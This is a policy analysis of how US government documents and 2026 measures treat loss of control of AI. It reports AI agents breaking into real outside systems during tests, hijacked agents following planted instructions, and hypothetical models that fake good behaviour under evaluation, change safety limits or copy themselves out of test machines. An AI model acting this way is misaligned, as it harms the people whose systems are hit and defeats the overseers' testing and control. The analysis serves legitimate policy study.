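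The passages on evaluation come under two objectives. The first, on an "AI evaluations ecosystem", presents testing as a way to measure performance and reliability. Agencies would get guidance on how to evaluate the systems they use, meet at least twice a year to compare methods, and fund testbeds in fields such as farming, transport and healthcare. A hospital could use these methods to check how often a diagnostic model misses a tumour, but they wouldn't show whether the model would resist being replaced unless someone added a test for that.

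The second objective is for the government to be at the forefront of evaluating national security risks in frontier models, with CAISI leading the work in partnership with developers. The plan lists cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and "novel security vulnerabilities". It mentions "backdoors and other malicious behavior" only in adversaries' AI systems. An official who followed the text closely would check a Chinese model for hidden malicious behaviour and an American model for dangerous knowledge it could give a terrorist. Although a developer's nationality is a good guide to whether it might have planted a backdoor, it is a poor guide to whether training has accidentally produced a model that deceives its operators.

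The passage on incident response, which covers preparations to limit damage to critical services "if systems fail", is the most neutral about causes. Response teams would get AI expertise and portable equipment, and agencies would revise their cybersecurity playbooks to cover AI. These teams would help if an agent got loose in a power company's network, whether a hacker or the agent itself was responsible, but they would be too late if no one could stop the system. In a comment for CNAS, Janet Egan compared AI to nuclear energy, where a couple of major accidents undid decades of progress. Her comparison gives even someone who cares only about American leadership a reason to prevent accidents.

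### The Genesis order

Trump's November 2025 order on the Genesis Mission put AI agents to work in government laboratories, with tools for "autonomous" experiments and manufacturing, according to the Federal Register text. The order's safeguards deal with security and outside access. The energy secretary must meet standards on classified information, supply chains and cybersecurity, and must hold outside users to "the highest standards of vetting and authorization".

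The order has no equivalent rules for the agents. Suppose an agent started by a vetted chemist changes the safety limits on a robotic reactor to improve its results. The vetting procedure can't catch this, because the chemist is who the records show, and the cybersecurity rules may not either, because the agent is using valid credentials. The Energy Department can write its own rules for agents, and its laboratories have long experience of handling dangerous equipment. But the president didn't ask it to write such rules, and the behaviour of the AI systems isn't among the six subjects the secretary must cover in each annual report.

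### The documents compared

| Document | Names the danger | Research | Testing | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 (October 2023) | Yes: evasion of human control | Partly: testbeds for safe AI | Yes: companies must report results | None |
| Security memorandum (October 2024) | Yes: autonomous malicious behaviour | Partly: general safety research, no new money | Yes, but voluntary | None |
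| Commission's recommendations (November 2024) | No | No | No | None |
| Stargate announcement (January 2025) | No | No | No | None |
| Vance's Paris speech (February 2025) | No | No | No | None |
| CAISI announcement (June 2025) | No | No | Partly: voluntary tests, autonomy not listed | None |
| AI Action Plan (July 2025) | No: only unpredictability and unforeseen risks | Partly: interpretability and control | Partly: autonomy not listed | None |
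| Genesis order (November 2025) | No | No | No | None |

The last column is the same under both presidents because neither Biden nor Trump made AI development conditional on safeguards against loss of control. The first and third columns changed. Under Biden, officials said that a system might evade human control and asked for evidence about it. From January 2025, officials no longer said this in these documents, and the testing that continued covered a different list of risks.

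The rows for speeches and the CAISI announcement deserve less weight, because a speech can't fund research and the announcement is only a press statement. The most significant gaps are in the commission's recommendations and Trump's Genesis order, because the commission proposed building AGI and the order gives AI agents control of physical equipment.

### Whether the concern survived or shrank

Several groups that worry about advanced AI were pleased with the Action Plan. ARI's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* describes a major investment in interpretability, control and robustness as "at the heart" of the plan. Bullock's *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (2025), written for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), lists the control passage, the national security evaluations and the preparations for AI emergencies among the plan's best features. Researchers at the Institute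 for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) counted 17 mentions of CAISI, whose survival had been in doubt until about six weeks earlier.

On this view, the concern about losing control remained, but in terms that a Republican White House could accept. This is plausible because Ball later said he had also written the plan for officials who would one day take AGI more seriously. Such an official could use the DARPA recommendation as written to fund a great deal of work on loss of control.

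ARI exaggerated, however. The control passage is one of the plan's 30 objectives, and its three recommendations came with no money. ARI also compared the evaluations to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines, but the plan doesn't require companies to get approval before selling an AI model. Bullock was more careful, writing that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out. Groups like these may have praised the passages they liked partly to get agencies to act on them.

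Critics believe that the concern shrank to reliability, misuse and foreign threats. Oliver Guest and Joe O'Brien of IAPS made this point in the same collection of comments that praised the plan. They accepted that the United States had good reasons to want dominance, but thought the focus on beating China downplayed a competitor that both countries might face, "powerful AI systems operating outside of any human's control". They suggested that the two governments agree to preserve features that make current systems easier to control, such as reasoning written in ordinary language. Aschenbrenner had wanted much the same rule for an American project.

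Their colleague Oscar Delaney noted that the plan provides for oversight of adversaries' AI but for little transparency from American developers. He was especially concerned about models that companies use internally before release. These matter for loss of control because a company's newest model may have access to the company's code and computers months before customers can use the model. Biden's order had covered such models by requiring information on training as well as on finished models. Delaney suggested legal protection for employees who report dangers.

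In its statement on the plan, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST, 2025) called the plan a missed opportunity to prepare for AGI, including the problem of keeping "effective control over such powerful systems". IST also saw a tension between investing in AI control and encouraging companies to publish their models' weights. If a company discovers that a model on its own servers has been deceiving users, it can withdraw the model the same day, but it can't recall copies that people have downloaded, and the monitoring on its servers doesn't cover them.

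IST was mainly concerned about Chinese laboratories and armed forces using the published models, but the same problem applies to loss of control. On the other hand, the plan points out that many academic experiments require access to the weights, and this is also true of research on control. A sensible policy might encourage publication of models too weak to do much harm by themselves and restrict the strongest ones, but the plan leaves the choice to developers, however capable the model is.

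The two readings differ partly because reliability and control overlap. *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, links the control passage to the military's difficulty with unpredictable systems. Caleb Withers of CNAS argued that the national security agencies can send developers "a demand signal for interpretable, controllable, and robust systems". If the Pentagon refused to buy models that nobody could explain, companies would have a commercial reason to study how their models work, and some of that knowledge would help people keep control of AI.

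Reliability research and control research stop overlapping when a system behaves well only while people are watching. A planning assistant could get a perfect score on a reliability test, with the right answer in all 10,000 trials, because it had detected that they were trials. A researcher working on control would assume that the good behaviour might be an act and would investigate what the monitoring would catch if it were. A government concerned only with reliability has no reason to fund that investigation, and the Action Plan doesn't give it one. The plan left room for research on loss of control, as the optimists say, but the critics are right that it dropped the explicit commitment to look for the problem.

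### What had materialised by late 2026

There is no clear public sign that DARPA has started the joint programme with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. DARPA had funded work on adversarial robustness for years before the plan, so a robustness project alone wouldn't show that it had acted on the recommendation. By Ball's estimate, most of the plan's actions were still unfinished in June 2026, so this one may be late. Agencies may also be keeping the work classified.

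The three executive orders that Trump signed with the plan dealt only with promoting American AI, not with the plan's security recommendations. Jenny Marron of IAPS warned that agencies with shrinking budgets and staff would have to prioritize, and that the security work might be neglected without an order or some other push. Her colleagues added that CAISI was not established by statute, so a later commerce secretary could close it without asking Congress.

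The CAISI evaluations did begin, and in September 2025 the centre published a comparison of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with leading American ones. The centre tested how well the models performed, how often they repeated the Chinese government's narratives, and how easily attackers could take them over. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails and ran harmful software.

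Those agents acted against their users' wishes because an attacker had told them to. This test of a foreign model's adversarial robustness closely matches the priorities in Lutnick's announcement and the Action Plan. It couldn't show whether any of the models, Chinese or American, would resist correction without an attacker's help. In 2026 Trump also gave an intelligence agency a role in assessing frontier models. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* says that assessment is for cyber risk and is voluntary for companies, and objects that the public would not see the test criteria or the results.

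## Loss of control in Congress and in the White House measures of 2026

In 2025, members of Congress talked about losing control of AI more openly than the White House did, some of them in a committee on competition from China.

### The China committee's hearing

On 25 June 2025 the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing called *Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead*. Some members departed from the title's race framing. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that American or Chinese AI "should not be released until we know it's safe". He said he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to comply with the laws that apply to people. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked whether "a loss of control by any nation-state, including our own" could create an independent AGI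 that the whole world would have to deal with.

Tokuda's question is difficult for both sides of the argument about racing. If a Chinese laboratory could lose control of a system that then harmed Americans, neither slowing down nor winning the race would be enough to protect the United States. Even if the United States won, the Chinese laboratory might finish six months later with worse safeguards. Only an agreement or help with safety research would reduce that danger directly.

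The hearing changed no rules. A select committee of this kind can investigate and recommend, but other committees handle legislation. No AGI Safety Act had become law by December 2026.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on 29 September 2025. Their bill would set up a compulsory testing programme in the Energy Department for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the main threshold in Biden's 2023 order. This threshold is easy to apply, but it misses models that become dangerous through better algorithms rather than more computing power.

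The bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" broadly, as one in which a system goes against its instructions, breaks or changes its operators' rules, acts beyond the scope they intended, or undermines their ability to oversee it and shut it down. A separate definition of scheming covers a system that deceives people about its abilities or goals. Read literally, the first definition would also cover a chatbot that replies in French when its user asked for English, so the testers would have to judge how serious each case was.

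The senators also define "artificial superintelligence", but their definition is closer to what most people call AGI. The system would have to match or exceed people in most domains, work by itself for long periods, and potentially modify itself in ways that could get round human control.

The department would run classified tests, have red teams attack the models, and estimate how likely the models were to escape control or help an adversary build weapons. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A company that released a covered model without taking part would face a civil penalty of at least $1 million a day. The minimum comes to $365 million a year, less than 2% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, so it might not deter the largest developers.

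As drafted, the bill requires a company to take part in the programme to release a model, but it doesn't require the model to pass the tests. A company could hand over its model, learn that the model had tried to disable its monitoring, and still release it. The requirement is stricter than anything in the executive documents of 2023 to 2025, but it doesn't ban the sale of unsafe models.

The results would go towards a plan for permanent oversight, which the energy secretary would send to Congress within about a year. If superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the department would also have to develop options for preventing or managing it, including "potential nationalization". So the bill that treats loss of control in most detail also raises the possibility of a government takeover. Aschenbrenner wanted the state to take charge partly to win, whereas Hawley and Blumenthal were considering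 a takeover to keep the technology under control, after which the state might decide not to build it.

Choosing the Energy Department also creates a problem. Its weapons laboratories know how to run classified tests, but two months after the bill the department also took charge of promoting AI through the Genesis Mission. Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely because its jobs of promoting and regulating nuclear power conflicted.

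The bill had not become law by December 2026. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

### The Pentagon's AGI committee

Congress passed one provision on AGI. Section 1535 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 required the defence secretary to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee.

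The committee has to forecast which kinds of AI could lead to AGI, follow what adversaries are doing, and propose how the Pentagon should evaluate, adopt and govern systems more advanced than any that exist today. Those tasks include reducing the risks, which could include work on loss of control, and competing with China. A planner could reasonably spend most of the committee's time on either.

The committee studies AGI but has no budget or instruction to acquire it, which is much less than the commission had asked for a year earlier. A Pentagon AGI programme could still start there, because its members will have worked out what the armed forces would want from one. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027, and the committee ends that December. Until the report appears, outsiders have little basis for judging whether the committee favours such a programme.

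### The White House measures

The White House returned to the subject in the summer of 2026. Over four months, President Trump signed two executive orders and an accord with companies, and announced a task force.

| Date | Measure | Who has to act | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Frontier-security order | Federal agencies; AI companies only if they volunteer | Misuse, mainly hacking, and theft by adversaries |
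| 29 September | Accord with AI companies | The companies that signed, voluntarily | Safety in general, including some loss of control |
| 29 September | Order renaming AI | Federal agencies | Public image |
| 4 October | Super Intelligence Force | Federal officials | The American lead |

### The frontier-security order

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of the June order on 21 May, but he cancelled the event because he disliked the text. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", according to Fortune (2026). The draft that Politico published the next day would have given the government access to the most advanced models 90 days before release. According to a consultant cited by PPC Land, the delay followed objections from the industry and from David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser.

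Twelve days later Trump signed the order without a ceremony. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that the period was now 30 days. An editor's note to Pompilio (2026), *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, describes the final text as nearly identical to the leaked draft.

Most of the binding instructions are about protecting computers. In the official text (Federal Register, 2026), Trump gives the committee responsible for national security systems 30 days to prioritise the cyber defence of those systems. The stated policy is to harden government and private systems, protect American inventions from theft by adversaries, and cultivate advanced AI capabilities, all by "working collaboratively with the private sector". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds civilian agencies' systems to those that officials must defend. AGORA's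 database entry, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, also lists a clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity.

Model testing is voluntary for companies. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, works on the testing arrangements with the federal cybersecurity agency and the Treasury. They develop a secret benchmark to decide which models count as frontier models, and the NSA runs it. A company can ask in advance whether a model it is still developing is likely to qualify.

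Suppose a participating company plans to release a model on 1 July. The NSA decides it is a frontier model, so officials get access from 1 June. They find it can break into a common type of hospital software, and they have four weeks to get hospitals to install a fix before anyone else can use the model. This is useful protection against misuse. A longer period would have allowed more repairs, but Fortune noted that companies in such a fast-moving industry might have found it too burdensome.

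The test helps less with loss of control. Officials can use a model's hacking ability to judge how much damage it could do if it escaped, but not whether it would try to escape. The NSA could also test for that, though the order is about cybersecurity and the benchmark is secret. The review also takes place in the month before release, after much of the company's own testing, and by then a dangerous model may already have had the chance to do something nobody intended.

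Trump's order only partly revives the safety review he abolished in January 2025. PPC Land argues that it is a revival because officials again get to see powerful models before the public does. But Biden's reports were compulsory and covered self-replication, whereas Trump's order lets companies decline to take part and does not cover loss of control in a comparable way.

### Models that broke into real systems

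A few weeks after the June order, companies began to report a kind of failure that the order had not been written to address. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that the tests were simulations, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

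The people who set up the tests are partly to blame. But in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic also judged the models' behaviour misaligned. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

Other developers had similar problems, as reported in CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

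These incidents showed that a model can cause real harm even when well-meaning staff are using it and it is trying to do what it was told. They were not full losses of control in the sense used here, since the developers could stop the models once they understood what was happening. They were not misuse either, because nobody at Anthropic wanted to attack those organisations.

The incidents can't explain the June order because they happened after it. They probably influenced the September accord. According to the summary in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the companies promised protections against unintended access to systems, which would be a strange promise if the accord were only about terrorists or China.

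The White House also faced other pressures, with midterm elections five weeks away. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes the White House meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears about AI, and mentions opposition to data centres from both parties' voters. Trump backed faster construction of data centres at the same meeting, so the accord may have been intended partly to make this easier to accept.

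### The September accord

The people who signed the accord with Trump on 29 September run most of the American companies at the frontier:

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic
- Greg Brockman of OpenAI
- Sundar Pichai of Google
- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta
- Elon Musk, for xAI
- Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes the chips

Rugaber and colleagues report that the accord has four voluntary steps, including "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to check whether the controls work, and a committee of each company's board to evaluate the auditor's reports. The signatories left open whether the steps would later become law.

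Large companies already handle their accounts this way, and it could help with the summer's problem. Suppose a company bans test machines from connecting to the internet. An auditor tries to reach an outside website from 50 of them and succeeds from two. The board committee reads the report and asks why. Unlike the NSA's review, this kind of check can happen long before a model is ready for release, while engineers are still experimenting with it.

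But financial auditors have detailed accounting standards and can get into legal trouble if they approve false figures, while AI auditors have no equally settled standards. A company could write weak controls, follow them perfectly and get a good report. If the auditor did find something alarming, the company would still decide what to do, and it might be about to lose customers to a rival.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing". He also suggested that about 10 people would "watch over the whole enterprise". Amodei was more cautious and said discussions were continuing on how to deal with the technology's "very real risks". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

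Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. That month the same news site, Nextgov, also reported that OpenAI agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and tried to hack an Education Department website. The government was therefore relying on OpenAI to police itself even though the company's agents had recently targeted a government website.

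The accord may be a little stronger than it looks. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and has often done so when companies broke their published privacy promises. A company that publicly promised external audits and then skipped them might face a similar case. But a case over a broken promise wouldn't guarantee that the promised controls were effective.

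### A new name for AI

On the same day, Trump signed an order titled *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). Federal agencies must replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their communications, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing laws keep the old term, according to Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'*. The president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*).

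The order places no duty on AI companies and does not address any danger. A Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) described the order as an effort to rebrand the technology amid calls to rein in its development.

This use of the term does cause confusion, however. The government's website SI.gov, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, says that "America is in a race for Super Intelligence" and that "We intend to win it." Someone who knew the older meaning would take this as the aim that Aschenbrenner proposed and the Action Plan left out. But the site then says that whoever builds the largest "SI ecosystem" will set global standards, which is the Action Plan's 2025 argument with one word changed. The site's initiatives include the Genesis Mission, a school competition and faster permits for data centres, and none resembles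 a programme to build a system far more capable than people.

The change could also make it harder to write rules about loss of control. If "Super Intelligence" includes spam filters, a senator who wants stricter rules for superintelligence would have to explain that the bill doesn't cover them. Hawley and Blumenthal's definition would prevent this confusion only if people read it.

### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

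Trump's own statements changed considerably that autumn. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Fifteen days later he signed the accord. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026).

That may be a smaller change of mind than it sounds, because a person can dismiss the idea that AI will kill everyone and still want companies to have auditors. And on 19 November, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

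His condition about China also predates the "hoax" remark. He gave the lead over China as his reason for rejecting the draft order in May, and he applied the same condition to guardrails in November. By then he would accept some safeguards, but only ones that caused little delay. A requirement to stop training after a bad test result would be much harder to reconcile with that condition.

### The Super Intelligence Force

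On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on social media and named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)). Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

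The Force is to coordinate federal work so that "America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and to protect Americans' interests. It will also consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* also describes its job as coordination and engagement. Trump's announcement puts no new requirements on companies and doesn't single out loss of control. The Force could address loss of control as part of protecting Americans, but so far the clearest part of its mandate is to keep the US ahead in superintelligence.

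The name suggests a Manhattan Project, but the Force doesn't have the four features of one:

- **Aim:** it is supposed to keep the United States ahead in "Super Intelligence", which now officially means AI of every kind. Building AGI would serve that aim, and so would selling more chips abroad.
- **Money:** Trump announced no budget for it.
- **Direction:** it coordinates federal agencies. Clayton has no new power to choose which models a company trains.
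- **Priority:** it brings no DX rating or other claim on chips and power.

As intelligence director, Clayton oversees the country's spy agencies, including the NSA, and could use their reports on Chinese laboratories to argue for a faster American effort. But in Trump's first term he ran the SEC, which supervises companies' financial disclosures and the auditors who check them, and he could use that experience to make the accord's audits more rigorous. The announcement alone doesn't show which of these Trump wanted him to do.

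### Oversight, or a step towards a project

The measures of 2026 give the government some of what a national AGI project would need. The NSA is building a secret way to rank models, officials can see the strongest ones early if companies agree, and the intelligence director can pass information from the industry directly to the president. If Trump or a later president decided to merge the laboratories, these officials would already know which models mattered.

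The White House responded to the summer's incidents by asking each company to hire an auditor and report to its own board. These steps only make sense if the companies will remain separate and keep deciding what to build, so the first real test of Aschenbrenner's forecast counted against it. He would probably still see these events as the beginning of what he predicted, because the incidents were a milder version of the frightening demonstration that he thought might change opinion in Washington. His forecast runs until 2028, and a worse incident might get a different response.

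The measures look much more like oversight of private developers than preparation for a state programme. But the oversight is weak, because companies can refuse the NSA's tests and leave the accord, and nobody in government has to look for the signs that Biden's order listed.

Officials have harsher tools outside these measures. Export controls like June's could stop a dangerous product from spreading abroad, but they wouldn't stop a model that had already escaped control inside its developer's network.

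The weakness could also matter for the national project. Suppose the NSA tests a model in 2027 and finds that it tries to copy itself out of the test machine. The company thinks the problem is minor and wants to release the model on time. Under the voluntary framework, officials could try to persuade the company to wait, but they would have no agreed procedure for making it do so. If persuasion failed, they might resort to a takeover because they had no milder option that worked. A law that let them delay a single release would give them one. People who oppose a government AGI project therefore have a reason to want such a law, even if they think loss of control is unlikely.
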